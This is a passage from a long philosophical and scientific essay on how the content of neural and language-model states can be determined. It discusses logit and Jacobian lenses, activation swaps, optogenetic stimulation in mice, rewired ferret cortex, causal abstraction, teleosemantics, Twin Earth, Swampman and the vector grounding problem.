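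The advantage on the first test is modest, and some of it is to be expected, since the test compares a description built from promoted tokens with text full of promoted tokens. Gur-Arieh and colleagues also call this test fairly noisy. The two kinds of description often differ. In a sample of 100 features whose descriptions had passed both tests, the researchers judged the input-based and vocabulary-based descriptions to be similar in 41 cases and to have no clear relation in 13. In the rest, one was more general than the other or each supplied a different part of the meaning.

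Output-based methods can also describe a feature that no known input activates. Gur-Arieh and colleagues tried to activate 1,850 such "dead" features with sentences written from their descriptions and with random combinations of the tokens behind those descriptions. This activated 62% of the features from the main activation stream and 9.1% of those from the model's other layers. But sentences written from the descriptions activated only 12% of these newly activated features, while a single token after the marker that opens a text was enough for 73%. Activating a feature with a single token shows that it wasn't dead, but is weaker evidence that its description was right.

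### Putting activations into words

Anthropic, the AI company that makes the Claude models, published a more careful form of vocabulary projection in July 2026. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues ask how a small change to an activation in layer $\ell$ would change the final layer, both at the same position in the text and at later ones. They average the answer over a thousand prompts:

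$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right], \qquad \text{lens}(h_\ell) = \text{softmax}\big(W_U\,\text{norm}(J_\ell h_\ell)\big)$$

The *Jacobian lens* is named after its matrix of derivatives, which is a Jacobian. It translates an activation from the middle of the model into the format of the final layer, then applies $W_U$ to produce a ranked list of words that the activation makes the model more likely to produce, now or later. Averaging over prompts removes effects specific to one context.

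For example, they gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". The word "spider" occurs in neither the prompt nor the answer, but it appears high in the lens's list at intermediate layers. To test whether the model uses this state, they exchanged the spider direction $\mathbf{v}_s$ for the ant direction $\mathbf{v}_t$. With $V = [\mathbf{v}_s\;\mathbf{v}_t]$, they measured how much of each direction the activation contained, $\mathbf{c} = V^{\dagger}h$, and swapped the two amounts:

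$$h_{\text{patched}} = h + V(\sigma(\mathbf{c}) - \mathbf{c})$$

If the activation had 3 units of spider and 0.5 of ant, the swap would give it 0.5 of spider and 3 of ant and leave everything else unchanged. After the swap, the model's answer changed from 8 to 6.

Across 50 prompts with an unstated intermediate step, such swaps produced the predicted answer 70% of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and 54% in the smaller Haiku 4.5. Swapping the intermediate concept took effect earlier in the network than swapping the answer, by about 17% of the model's depth. This suggests that the model computes the animal first and then the number of legs, and makes it less likely that the swaps work only because the ant direction contains some "6".

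Researchers can also ask the model itself. In another experiment, Gurnee and colleagues told the model in the prompt that a thought might have been implanted in its activations and asked what it detected. They added the direction for one word, such as "lightning", while the model read the question. In most trials the model named the word in its reply, at the point where the answer was due and not earlier.

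These methods need different kinds of supervision:

| Method | What the researcher supplies | Source of the words |
|---|---|---|
| Logit lens (vocabulary projection of an activation) | Nothing beyond the model | The model's vocabulary |
| Tuned lens | Text, with the model's own predictions as training targets | The model's vocabulary |
| Jacobian lens | A thousand unlabelled prompts | The model's vocabulary |
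| Asking about an implanted direction | A question, and a direction whose word she already knows | The model's reply |

The tuned lens needs no human labels either, but Gurnee and colleagues found that it tends to skip ahead to the model's final answer because it is trained to predict that answer.

### Stimulation in place of a stimulus

Neuroscientists can now run a similar test on a living brain. Carrillo-Reid, Han and colleagues (2019), in *Controlling Visually Guided Behavior by Holographic Recalling of Cortical Ensembles*, trained thirsty mice to lick for water when they saw stripes drifting in one direction (the "Go" stimulus) but not when the stripes drifted at right angles to it. In trained mice, a group of about 14 neurons in the primary visual cortex reliably fired together for the Go stripes. The researchers identified neurons that tended to trigger the rest of the group and activated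 only those with patterned laser light.

With no stripes on the screen, activating two of these neurons could activate the whole group, and the mouse licked only when this happened. Activating 6 to 13 neurons outside the group while the Go stripes were visible lowered the mice's performance from 81.5% to 66.8%.

When a mouse licked at the wrong stripes, a group of neurons resembling the Go group had become active. We would also expect this if the state has the content "Go stripes" and is sometimes false, as when a person mistakes a fox for a cat.

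Marshel, Kim and colleagues (2019), in *Cortical layer-specific critical dynamics triggering perception*, used a similar technique in mice that had learned to distinguish between orientations. They stimulated neurons that had earlier responded to visual stimuli, recreating much the same activity. The mice then behaved as if they had seen the corresponding pattern. Small groups of neurons in layer 5, deep in the cortex, were as effective as larger groups nearer the surface. Marshel and colleagues also report that the activity following stimulation predicted the animals' behaviour and resembled natural responses to visual stimuli.

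That resemblance matters because an artificial pattern might produce a lick by an unnatural route. *Probing inter-areal computations with a two-photon holographic mesoscope* describes another way to check, which is to stimulate neurons in the primary visual cortex that prefer the same orientation while recording from surrounding areas. A decoder trained only on responses to real stripes could classify the activity produced by stimulation alone.

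None of these experiments started with an unlabelled state. *Recurrent pattern completion drives the neocortical representation of sensory inference* is a clear example of the usual procedure. The researchers first recorded how several thousand neurons responded to a known set of images, then sorted the neurons by those responses, and then stimulated the ones they had selected. The experiments therefore show that a state has the effects its input-based label predicts, but not that someone could have found the label from the effects.

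The evidence from people is less clear-cut. In *Electrical Stimulation of Human Fusiform Face-Selective Regions Distorts Face Perception*, Parvizi, Jacques and colleagues (2012) stimulated two sites in a patient's fusiform gyrus, which contains the fusiform face area, through electrodes already implanted for medical reasons. The patient, who was looking at Parvizi, told him, "You just turned into somebody else" (Science News, *Study gives a jolt to brain researchers seeking to understand face blindness*). His perception of other body parts and objects didn't change (Medical Xpress, 2012). This is good evidence that activity at these sites contributes to seeing faces, but the current altered a face that was already in view, whereas the lasers replaced the stripes for the mice.

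A site's response to faces doesn't guarantee that stimulating it changes how faces look. In *Electrical Stimulation of the Left and Right Human Fusiform Gyrus*, Rangarajan, Hermes and colleagues (2014) found face-selective responses on both sides of the brain, but only stimulation on the right changed how faces looked. On the left, stimulating strongly face-selective sites produced other visual effects, such as phosphenes (flashes of light seen when there is no light). In *Fast temporal dynamics and causal relevance of face processing in the human temporal cortex*, researchers stimulated 52 fusiform sites, 24 of them face-selective. They reported distorted faces at only some of the face-selective sites, and they call these reports anecdotal.

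We probably shouldn't conclude that the left-hand sites represent flashes. An electrode excites many neurons at once, in a pattern that no face would produce, so its effects may be weak evidence of what the natural pattern does.

### Action as a second source of evidence

Buzsáki thinks the brain needs a second source of evidence to interpret the firing of neurons that respond to a rose, and that it gets this evidence by acting. When an animal moves its eyes or head, the circuits that issue the command also send a copy of it to sensory areas, so the brain can compare what it did with how its sensory activity changed. In his view, a firing pattern acquires meaning through the actions it leads to and their consequences.

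This comparison needs no experimenter, because both records are inside the brain. It also lets an animal discover its own mistakes. For example, someone who mistakes a fox for a cat and bends down to stroke it will probably see it run away.

Comparing a motor command with its sensory result shows only how some patterns of firing follow others, because both are patterns of firing. If someone mistook a tame fox for a cat and stroked it, and the fox liked being stroked, acting would confirm the mistake. How action could give content to a state that leads to no action, such as an idle thought about a cat that died years ago, is also unclear. A defender could say that earlier actions gave the pattern its meaning, but then its content depends on its history and not just on what it causes now.

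### One behaviour, several contents

The mouse's lick is consistent with several contents. The active group could mean that the stripes are drifting in the rewarded direction, that water is available, or "lick now". "Lick now" is somewhat less likely, because the group became active within half a second of the stripes appearing, while licking began after about 1.2 seconds. An experimenter could try to separate the first two by rewarding the other stripes instead. If the group stands for the direction of drift, it should keep responding to the original stripes. If it stands for water, it should start responding to the new ones. But this test again relies on the experimenter's knowledge of the inputs.

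A state's effects also depend on the person's other states. The thought that a cat is in the room leads one person to stroke it and another, who is allergic, to leave. To work out the content of that thought from her leaving, we would already need to know the contents of other states, such as her belief that cats make her sneeze and her desire to avoid sneezing.

Testing more behaviours can help identify what a state means. Gurnee and colleagues took prompts about France that asked for its capital, its language or its continent, and replaced the France direction with the one for China. In this example, the model gave the Chinese capital, the Chinese language and Asia. A direction that meant only "Paris" wouldn't explain all three changes. The full experiment used 16 such questions about countries, months, animals and numbers. The swap produced the answer for the new concept in 76 of 192 trials,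 and in 101 when the researchers doubled its strength. Failures were concentrated where the lens had detected little of the original concept.

Different uses of a state sometimes point to different contents. Gurnee and colleagues gave the model a passage in Spanish and swapped the Spanish direction for the French one. When asked what language the passage was in, the model answered "French", and when asked for a famous author in that language, it named Victor Hugo instead of García Márquez. But when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. It is therefore unclear whether the model represented the passage as Spanish or as French.

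The model seems to represent the language in more than one state. The swap changed the state it uses to answer questions about the language, but not whatever it uses to write in it. A related experiment supports this. The model could break lines at the right width even though no numbers appeared in the lens, and swapping numbers in the forties for numbers in the sixties didn't move the line breaks. When asked how long a line was, the model answered "46", and the same swap changed the answer to "65". The lens therefore finds content that the model can report, but it can miss content that the model uses in other ways.

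### Output words are labels

A researcher who reads "spider" in a lens's output is using a label. Inside the model, a token is a position in a list. If someone replaced the printed form of every token with a meaningless string, the activations, the Jacobian and the effects of every swap would not change. But the researcher would see only a ranked list of meaningless strings, which would do little to show that the model had been computing something about spiders.

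The vocabulary is also an incomplete set of labels. The standard Jacobian lens has directions only for single tokens, and Gur-Arieh and colleagues note that words may not suit some features, such as those that track position in the text. Gurnee and colleagues split the model's representation of a concept into a part that the lens's words could express and a remainder. The expressible part typically accounted for only 6–7% of the variance, but it had most of the effect on what the model reported thinking of. Swapping that part put the substitute concept among the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% when the remainder was swapped.

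I think something is still gained, because nobody has to label the internal states one by one. The printed vocabulary provides *anchors*, which are independently known correspondences between states and outside items that can be used to establish other correspondences. In the spider prompt, these anchors made it possible to name a state that no researcher had paired with a picture or description of a spider.

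### When the mapping does the work

*Causal abstraction* uses patching to test a complete hypothesis about how a network works. A researcher writes a simple algorithm with named intermediate variables, such as "the giver is the friend named first", and matches each variable to part of the network's activations. If changing the matched activations always has the same effect on the output as changing the variable in the algorithm, the network counts as implementing the algorithm. The usual score is *interchange intervention accuracy*, the share of patches for which the network and the algorithm give the same output.

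A variable may not correspond to particular neurons, so the researcher first applies a reversible transformation $\phi$, called an alignment map, to the activations. She patches some of the transformed coordinates, then applies $\phi^{-1}$ to return to the original coordinates. She trains $\phi$ so that the patched network's outputs match the algorithm's.

Sutter and colleagues prove that this test excludes almost nothing if $\phi$ may be as complicated as we like. Any algorithm for the task then fits the network perfectly, provided that the network solves the task and has room for the algorithm's variables in the right order. The theorem also assumes that the possible inputs are countable, that different inputs always produce different activations in every layer, and that every output is reachable from every layer.

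Roughly, this works because the input can still be recovered from each activation. A complicated enough map can therefore compute any variable the researcher chooses, and can then find an activation that leads to the required output. Suppose a network classifies whether a picture shows an animal. One algorithm might first determine whether the thing is a cat, and another whether it is furry, before each uses the rest of the picture to decide whether it is an animal. Under the theorem's assumptions, the network implements both algorithms.

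The experiments show that training can find such maps in practice. Sutter and colleagues used Pythia language models, with 31 million to 410 million parameters, and the task about who gave what to whom. With a non-linear map, the algorithm perfectly fitted models with random weights, even though those models couldn't do the task. In a small network that compared pairs of items, a complex map scored over 80% before the network was trained. In such a case, the "cat" variable's apparent causal role would come largely from the map.

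One reply is to allow only linear maps, which can rotate the activation space but not bend it. With that restriction, the fit for the largest Pythia model improved roughly as the model learned the task, and became nearly perfect only at the end of training. This looks like a much better test, although Sutter and colleagues say they cannot formally justify preferring linear maps, and there is evidence that networks encode some things non-linearly. Even the linear map sometimes scored higher than the model's own accuracy, so it may have learned part of the task itself.

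The objection applies less to the Jacobian lens, because nobody trains its map to fit a hypothesis. Gurnee and colleagues calculate the map from the model's average derivatives, then test whether swaps have the predicted effects. The mouse experiments have a different safeguard. The researchers checked that the activity they produced resembled the activity that real stripes produce, whereas a complicated alignment map can insert activations that no ordinary input would cause.

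Another reply is that a genuine match should generalise. Sutter and colleagues trained the non-linear map on sentences with one set of names, and it scored poorly on sentences with entirely different names. A map that had found a state for the order of the friends should have worked whatever they were called. But the same maps did generalise to new sentences with familiar names, so the test is informative only if it varies the right thing. To choose names as the thing to vary, a researcher must already have a view about what the state is supposed to represent.

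## Does content depend on history and on the outside world?

On several well-known theories, content is wide, which means that what a person's cat pattern is about depends partly on which animals she lives among, or on how evolution and learning gave her the pattern. If these theories are right, a researcher could know everything that goes on inside her head, including all that the pattern does there, and still not know what it is about.

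### Indication and the problem of error

The philosopher Fred Dretske began with a relation that is stricter than mutual information. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* entry gives his definition. A state $R$ *indicates* a condition $C$ on some occasion if $C$ obtains and

$$P(C \mid R) = 1$$

provided that certain background "channel conditions" hold.

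Suppose the cat pattern occurs 100 times, 97 times with a cat in view and 3 times with a fox at dusk. The probability of a cat given the pattern is 0.97 rather than 1, so the pattern doesn't indicate cats. If good light counts as a channel condition, the pattern may indicate cats by day, but at dusk it indicates nothing about them. In either case, it can't indicate a cat that isn't there, so if content were simply indication, nobody could mistake a fox for a cat.

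Dretske proposed in 1986 that a representation is a state with the *function* of indicating something. Things often fail to perform their functions, so a representation can be wrong.

He used bacteria to illustrate a difficulty with this. Some ocean bacteria that live without oxygen contain tiny magnets that steer them towards magnetic north, and so down into mud with little oxygen. A bar magnet held nearby can lead them upwards to their death. This counts as an error if the magnets' function is to indicate oxygen-free mud, but not if it is to indicate the direction of the local magnetic field. The bacteria's history of natural selection fits both descriptions, because they found the mud by following the field.

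Light reflected from a cat forms a pattern on the retina, and retinal cells fire in response. A brain state that indicates the cat through these steps also indicates the steps themselves. We then need to explain why the state is about the cat rather than one of the steps, which philosophers call the problem of *distal content*.

Dretske answered that the animal must be able to learn any number of new ways of detecting the same thing. Someone who knows cats by sight can learn to recognise them by their purring, and later by a scratching at the door. So there is no fixed list of sights and sounds that the state could be about instead of cats. Philosophers dispute whether this works, and it seems to deny content to anything an animal can perceive from birth. Dretske later dropped learning as a general requirement.

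### Mistakes that depend on correct uses

Jerry Fodor tried to separate errors from correct uses without appealing to functions. In *A Theory of Content* (1990), he argued that errors depend on correct uses, but correct uses don't depend on errors. He called this *asymmetric dependence*. In the case of the fox:

$$(\text{fox at dusk} \to R) \ \text{depends on}\ (\text{cat} \to R), \ \text{but not the reverse}$$

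We can test this by imagining each link broken in turn. If cats no longer caused the pattern, foxes wouldn't cause it either, since they cause it only by being mistaken for cats. But if the person learned to tell foxes from cats at dusk, cats would still cause the pattern. The pattern is therefore about cats, and its response to foxes is an error.

A frog is a harder case. Frogs snap at small, dark, moving things, which are usually insects but can be pellets that an experimenter moves past them. A frog can't tell a suitable pellet from a fly, so its neural state couldn't be linked to one without being linked to the other. Both links depend on the frog's response to anything small, dark and moving. Fodor accepted that the state is therefore about small dark things, and that a frog that swallows a pellet has made no perceptual mistake.

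Fodor's test also seems to imply that the pattern is about the appearance of cats rather than cats themselves. If cats looked completely different, they would stop causing the pattern, but anything with the old appearance would still cause it. Like Dretske, Fodor could reply that cats cause the pattern in countless ways and that no single appearance is essential. A more basic objection is that he doesn't explain why foxes cause the pattern only because cats do. If he said that the person mistakes foxes for cats, he would already be assuming that one of her states is about cats.

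### What a state was selected for

Hearts pump blood and also make a thumping noise, but only the pumping helped earlier animals survive. On the *selected-effects* account, this is why a heart's function is to pump. The account defines a thing's function as whatever its predecessors did that explains why things of that kind still exist. A heart that can't pump still has this function, which is why we say it is malfunctioning. *Teleosemantic* theories explain content in terms of such functions.

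Ruth Millikan's version of teleosemantics focuses on the part of the system that uses a state, which she calls its *consumer*. *Swampman, teleosemantics and kind essences* (Papineau, 2022) gives the basic formula, on which a state $R$ has the content $C$ if $C$ is the condition under which the behaviour $R$ prompts will fulfil the consumer's function.

For the frog, the consumer is the machinery that shoots out the tongue. Its function is to provide food, because that is how it helped ancestral frogs leave descendants. The state's content is whatever had to be true for snapping to feed those frogs. There had to be food where the tongue landed, so the state means roughly "frog food there now". If only a pellet is there, the state is false. This also helps explain why the content is distal, meaning that the state is about the food rather than the reflected light or retinal firing, since only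 the food nourished the frogs.

A state can even be false most of the time. Suppose a rabbit's alarm state occurs 100 times, and a hawk is near only five of those times. The probability of a hawk given the alarm is 0.05, far too low for the alarm to indicate a hawk in Dretske's sense. But if running for cover saved rabbits only when a hawk was near, then on Millikan's theory the alarm can still mean that a hawk is near.

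Evolution probably didn't equip humans with a state for cats, so learning has to select one instead. A child may learn to hold out her hand and call softly when the state occurs, because doing so has often brought her a purring cat. If a fox at dusk triggers the state, the state is false, because foxes played no part in those successes. But if cats are the only furry animals she has met, every success also involved a furry animal, so it is unclear whether the state is about cats or furry animals. PhilPapers' *Teleological accounts of mental content* calls this kind of indeterminacy the main objection to teleosemantics.

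Karen Neander's theory focuses on what produces a state. Collier, in *Seeing Past Causes*, summarises her 2017 view as the claim that a non-conceptual state is about $F$ if and only if it has the function of being caused by $F$. The frog's visual system responds to things because they are small, dark and moving, and it cannot respond to their nutritional value. On Neander's view, the frog's state is therefore about small, dark, moving things, as Fodor also held.

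| Theory | What the frog's state is about | Is the frog's state wrong about a pellet? | Is the cat pattern wrong about a fox? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dretske's indication, without functions | Whatever is certain to be there when it occurs | No | No, because indication can't be false |
| Fodor's asymmetric dependence | Something small, dark and moving | No | Yes |
| Millikan's teleosemantics | Frog food | Yes | Yes, if cats explain the past successes |
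| Neander's teleosemantics | Something small, dark and moving | No | The theory covers only non-conceptual states |

Millikan and Neander can disagree about the content of the frog's state even if they agree about every event in its history. So determining content from history also requires deciding which part of that history is relevant.

One objection to Millikan's choice is that a frog also needed oxygen and gravity to benefit from a fly, but nobody wants to say that its state is about oxygen. Some philosophers reply on her behalf that content includes only conditions specific to the state, and oxygen is there whether or not the state occurs. Another objection is that the frog wouldn't have benefited if the fly had been infected or a crow had been nearby, so her theory seems to imply that the state means "uninfected food with no crow about". Millikan answers that the frog's visual system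 receives no signals that carry such detailed information, so it can't have the function of producing a state that corresponds to it. That seems reasonable, but it moves her theory closer to Neander's, because what the producer can detect now limits the content.

Pietroski's 1992 story of the kimu is harder to answer. Kimu are imaginary creatures, all colour-blind until a mutation gives some of them a state that red things cause and makes them enjoy looking at red. These mutants climb a hill each morning to see the sunrise, and so avoid the predators that hunt below. Since the state spread because it helped kimu escape predators, Millikan's theory seems to imply that the state is about the absence of predators, even if a kimu couldn't recognise a predator.

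### Identical brains in different places

In papers published in 1973 and 1975, Hilary Putnam imagined Twin Earth, a planet just like ours except that the clear liquid in its rivers is a different compound, "XYZ", instead of H₂O. In 1750, nobody on either planet could have told the two liquids apart. Putnam argued that people on Earth were nevertheless referring to H₂O when they said "water", and that their doubles were referring to XYZ.

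Human bodies are largely water, which complicates Putnam's example, so this version uses cats instead. Suppose that Twin Earth has animals that look, move and purr exactly like cats but have a different ancestry and internal chemistry. A woman on Earth and her double on Twin Earth have identical brains, and the same pattern occurs in the woman's brain when a cat walks in as in her double's when one of the other animals does. If Putnam's reasoning is right, the woman's pattern is about cats and her double's is about the other animals. Recordings from the two brains would be identical, so no analysis of them could reveal the difference.

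Tyler Burge argued in 1979 that the content of a belief can depend on the believer's social surroundings. A man who thinks he has arthritis in his thigh is wrong, because arthritis is a disease of the joints. In a community that also used the word "arthritis" for thigh pains, a man with an identical brain would have a different belief, which might be true.

One reply is that the two women do share a content, such as "furry purring animal of the kind found around here", and that this narrow content explains why they behave alike. Some philosophers describe it as a rule that takes a person's surroundings and gives a wide content:

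$$f(\text{Earth}) = \text{cats}, \qquad f(\text{Twin Earth}) = \text{twin-cats}$$

An observer who discovered this rule from a recording would still need to know which planet the recording came from. Others reject Putnam's conclusion and say that, before anyone knew the chemistry, "water" covered both liquids. This view is defensible for how people used the word in 1750, but less convincing for someone who intends "cat" to mean whatever kind of animal her own cat belongs to.

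Teleosemantic theories usually lead to Putnam's answer, since the women learned from different animals. An earlier version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry says that a defender of teleosemantics could also accept narrow content. Whether meaning could lie wholly inside a system is a separate question.

### A brain with no past

In Donald Davidson's 1987 thought experiment, lightning strikes a swamp and by chance assembles an exact physical copy of a living man. The copy, Swampman, walks home and feeds the cat. He has the right surroundings but no history, since he has no ancestors and has never learned anything. On a historical theory, none of his states has a function, so he isn't thinking about the cat or anything else.

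Many people find this absurd. *Teleosemantics and Swampman* reports an informal survey in which the author's colleagues gave this case as their main reason for not accepting teleosemantics. Papineau, who defends the theory, concedes that it would seem odd to deny that Swampman can represent the wetness of the water he is standing in.

Papineau also describes two theories that keep much of teleosemantics but don't make content depend on history. *Success semantics* says that a belief is true in the circumstances in which the actions it prompts would satisfy the person's desires, and that a desire is for whatever outcome typically makes it go away. The other theory keeps biological functions but defines them by what helps an organism flourish now. Both allow Swampman to think about the cat, and both explain when his behaviour will succeed.

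Papineau defends the role of history by analogy with water. People first recognised water by its surface properties, and chemists later discovered that it is H₂O. Something that looked and tasted like water but wasn't H₂O wouldn't be water. Similarly, he argues, we recognise representations by what they do, but scientists have found that they share a history of selection. Swampman has no such history, so on this view his states would only look like representations.

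Peter Schulte objected in 2020 that the analogy with water fails. Being H₂O explains why water behaves as it does. Water also covers 71% of the Earth, but that explains none of its behaviour. A history of selection looks more like this second kind of property, since Swampman's states work exactly as ours do without one. Papineau replies that Schulte takes too narrow a view of what can unify a natural kind, and that a shared history can do so.

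Papineau's defence relies on Swampman being imaginary. A real animal that was the first to have a useful inner state, through a new mutation, would be a harder case for him, because selection wouldn't yet have favoured that state. He also allows that history may add little to our understanding of how representation works today. This concession may matter more than Swampman to someone interpreting a recording, because it means she could learn a good deal about what a state does for an animal without settling whether history is essential to its content.

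### Selection needs no labels, but the observer does

Frogs that caught food left more descendants than frogs that didn't, and on Millikan's theory this natural selection is enough to give the state its content without anyone labelling it. Learning can work in the same way when the reward is a meal or a purring cat and no teacher says the word. These theories therefore have an answer to the complaint that meaning exists only for the experimenter.

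But to find out what a state means, an observer has to know about the past, which a recording of the brain doesn't include. She must discover what the frog's ancestors ate and describe it as food, insects, or small dark things, and that description is a label. With only recordings from a man and his swamp duplicate, she couldn't tell which of them had thoughts.

A brain's structure can still be evidence about its history. Chance almost never produces anything so intricate, so an observer can be confident that some kind of selection was involved. It is much harder to infer from the structure alone whether a state helped animals find flies or avoid hawks.

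### Ferrets that see with their auditory cortex

Neuroscientists can change part of an animal's history and see what difference it makes. In newborn ferrets, surgery can redirect fibres from the eye into the auditory thalamus, which normally passes signals from the ears to the auditory cortex. The auditory cortex then develops with signals from the eye.

*A map of visual space induced in primary auditory cortex* (Roe, Pallas and colleagues) found that the auditory cortex of these ferrets contained an orderly map of the retina instead of one of the cochlea, the part of the inner ear that detects sound. The cochlea arranges sounds along one dimension, by frequency, whereas the retina has two dimensions, so the cortex had developed a kind of map it wouldn't normally contain. *Induction of visual orientation modules in auditory cortex* (Sharma, Angelucci and Sur) found that neurons preferring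 the same visual orientation were grouped together, as they are in the visual cortex.

To find out how the ferrets used this activity, von Melchner, Pallas and Sur (2000) rewired only one hemisphere. They trained the ferrets to go to one reward spout after a sound and to another after a light, with the lights placed where the normal hemisphere would process them. They then presented lights in the part of the visual field that only the rewired pathway served, and the ferrets went to the spout for lights. The ferrets could also distinguish stripes of different widths through this pathway, although less finely than through a normal one.

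Where activity occurs therefore doesn't settle what it is about. A researcher who inferred from an anatomical map that this activity represents sound would be wrong about these animals. The experiment is also a problem for any theory that says only evolution gives states their functions. Evolution presumably selected the auditory cortex for processing sound, so such a theory might imply that the ferret's cortex wrongly represents a sound whenever a light appears. That is hard to reconcile with the ferret's choice of the spout for lights. Teleosemantics can avoid this result by accepting that new functions can also come from learning, or from selection among neural connections during development. Papineau accepts both sources.

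The ferret experiments don't show that content is wide. Redirecting the fibres changed the organisation of the cortex, so a rewired ferret differs from a normal one in its brain as well as its history. A defender of narrow content can say that the internal differences determine content and the inputs merely caused them. To test Putnam's claim, an experimenter would need two animals with identical brains and different histories. The experiments also relied on labelled inputs, since the experimenters knew which stimulus was a light and had taught the ferrets which spout went with it.

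### Can text give a language model contents?

A language model also has a history, and its developers know far more about it than biologists know about a frog's. In *The Vector Grounding Problem*, Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023) use teleosemantics to ask whether a model trained only on text can have states about anything other than text. They first circulated the paper in April 2023, and the journal version appeared in February 2026.

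The title refers to Stevan Harnad's "symbol grounding problem" of 1990. Harnad imagined trying to learn Chinese from nothing but a Chinese–Chinese dictionary. Each unfamiliar word leads only to more unfamiliar words. Language models process vectors instead of symbols, but Coelho Mollo and Millière think that a similar problem arises for them. They distinguish five things that people call grounding:

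- *Referential grounding* connects a representation to what it is about, for example the state for "cat" to cats.
- *Sensorimotor grounding* connects it to sensory or motor representations in the same system, such as an image of a cat.
- *Relational grounding* connects it to other representations, such as those for "pet" and "furry".
- *Communicative grounding* is what two speakers achieve when they adjust to each other until they mean the same thing by "cat".
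- *Epistemic grounding* connects a word to information in a knowledge base.

They argue that only referential grounding solves the problem, because the other kinds connect representations to further representations. They make a partial exception for words like "and", whose meaning may consist entirely of the inferences they allow.

To be referentially grounded on their account, a state must carry information about something in the world, and a process of selection must have given it the function of doing so. The first condition is fairly easy to meet. People write about cats because they have encountered them, so text carries information about cats, and so do states in a model trained on that text. The connection is indirect, but most people's thoughts about enriched uranium also depend on what others have told them.

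One might object that people can learn from testimony only because they have already connected some of their words to the world directly. Coelho Mollo and Millière acknowledge that a text-only model differs from us in depending entirely on human intermediaries, but they argue that this doesn't rule out reference. In their view, a state can inherit its connection to the world and still have content that doesn't depend on an interpreter.

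The second condition is harder, because a model's immediate task is to predict the next token. Their main argument concerns the further training that developers give to chatbots. In one common method, *direct preference optimisation*, a judge compares two answers to a question $x$ and chooses the better one, $y_w$, over the worse one, $y_l$. Training then reduces

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_w|x)}{\pi_0(y_w|x)} - \beta\log\frac{\pi(y_l|x)}{\pi_0(y_l|x)}\right)$$

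Here $\pi$ is the probability the model now gives to an answer, $\pi_0$ is the probability it gave before this training, $\sigma$ converts any number into one between 0 and 1, and $\beta$ controls how strongly the method discourages the model from changing. The loss falls as the preferred answer becomes more likely relative to the rejected one. Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that if judges prefer true answers, training favours internal states that carry information about the world. Those states then have the function of carrying that information, and the model can misrepresent the world when they fail to do so.

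Training on a judge's preferences gives the states a history of selection, but that selection relies on labels. Facts about cats affect the formula only through the judge's choice of the preferred answer, $y_w$, and the judge already understands both answers. She also rewards what she believes to be true, so whenever the judges are right, a state that tracks whether cats can taste sweetness would do as well as one that tracks what judges think about it. The training record alone doesn't settle which of these a state represents, a problem much like deciding whether a frog's state represents food or small dark things.

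Grindrod objected in 2024 that such a marginal procedure is unlikely to be what gives a model's states content, since models are already impressive before it. Coelho Mollo and Millière reply that how well a system performs and whether its states have content are separate questions. Simple animals can have states with content, and a small amount of training can introduce a new standard of correctness.

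Coelho Mollo and Millière argue more tentatively that predicting text may sometimes be enough. Their example is Othello-GPT, a small model that other researchers trained only on lists of moves in the board game Othello. It developed directions in its activation space for whether each square was "mine", "yours" or "empty". When researchers changed a square from "yours" to "mine" in the activations, the model's predicted moves changed to suit the altered board. Coelho Mollo and Millière conclude that training selected these states because they track the board. But the moves completely determine the position on the board, so tracking the board is also tracking a fact about the list of moves. A text about a cat does not determine the facts about the cat in this way. They accept that games are a special case and expect prediction alone to work only in limited domains.

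They also apply the Swampman thought experiment to language models. If a randomly initialised network happened to have exactly the same weights as a trained chatbot, it would produce the same answers, so running the two networks wouldn't show which one had been trained. They hold that the random network's states would still have no content until further training gave them functions.

On Coelho Mollo and Millière's account, adding images or a body to a language model isn't enough either. They doubt that CLIP has referential grounding, because it is trained only to match pictures with captions. SayCan connects a language model to a robot, but the robot's successes and failures don't train the language model, so they add nothing to its grounding. In a 2026 Brains Blog post about the paper, Coelho Mollo and Millière say that newer models that learn from images, language and action together are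 more promising, because their training favours states that help a robot achieve a result in the world.

A commenter on the post asked how this differs from a thermostat-like controller, whose settings engineers also choose because they guide successful behaviour. Supporters could accept that simple devices have simple contents, but the comparison shows how little the account requires if selection by human designers counts.

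Two papers published later in 2026 take different sides. Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground ‘Grounding’?*, agrees that referential grounding is the relevant kind but argues that the problem remains unsolved. *Beyond Hooking Onto the World* (2026) is more sympathetic but gives relational grounding a larger role. It holds that if models refer at all, they do so because people's use of words to refer has left patterns of relations in language, and training turns these into stable numerical relations inside the model.

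Even if training gives a model's states content, ordinary words like "cat" may not describe that content correctly. Coelho Mollo and Millière suggest in their post that models may divide up the world in ways that match human concepts poorly or not at all, because they learned under such different pressures from humans. An engineer could then know a model's whole training history and still have no ordinary word for what a state is about.

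## Can similarity to other states single out the state for "cat"?

Anyone with a recording of neural states can work out how similar they are without knowing what caused them or what they evolved to do. According to *structural* theories of content, these similarities help determine what the states mean. On this view, a state means "cat" partly because it is very similar to the state for "dog", less similar to the one for "horse", and hardly similar to the one for "car".

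### Meaning as a position

The philosopher Paul Churchland defended a theory of this kind in a 1989 book. He treated each activity pattern as a point in activation space and held that points close together have similar meanings. In *How Can I Know What You Think?*, Laakso and Cottrell (1998) mention psychological findings that the theory would explain. For example, people tend to agree about which things are alike, and they recognise a word more quickly just after a related one.

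Churchland later illustrated the idea with a network that Cottrell and a colleague had built to recognise faces. Townsend (2023), in *Representation in Neural Networks*, describes how the network arranged photographs in its *hidden layer*, the units between the input and the output. Pictures without a face fell in one region and faces in another, and the face region split into male and female parts. The average of the points in a region is its *prototype*, and a point halfway between the male and female prototypes corresponded to a face of ambiguous sex. Some of this arrangement came from labels, because the builders had trained the network to report whether each face was male or female.

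In Churchland's early version, a point's meaning depended on its coordinates. For animals, one axis might measure furriness, another size and a third purring. The state for "cat" would then be a point high on the furriness and purring axes and low on the size axis.

### The axes need meanings too

Jerry Fodor and Ernest Lepore criticised this view, which they called *state-space semantics*, in a 1992 book. Coordinates of (0.9, 0.2, 0.8) describe a cat only if the axes stand for fur, size and purring. If the axes stood for heat, saltiness and thickness, the same coordinates might describe a soup. So Churchland had explained the meaning of "cat" by assuming that the axes already had meanings.

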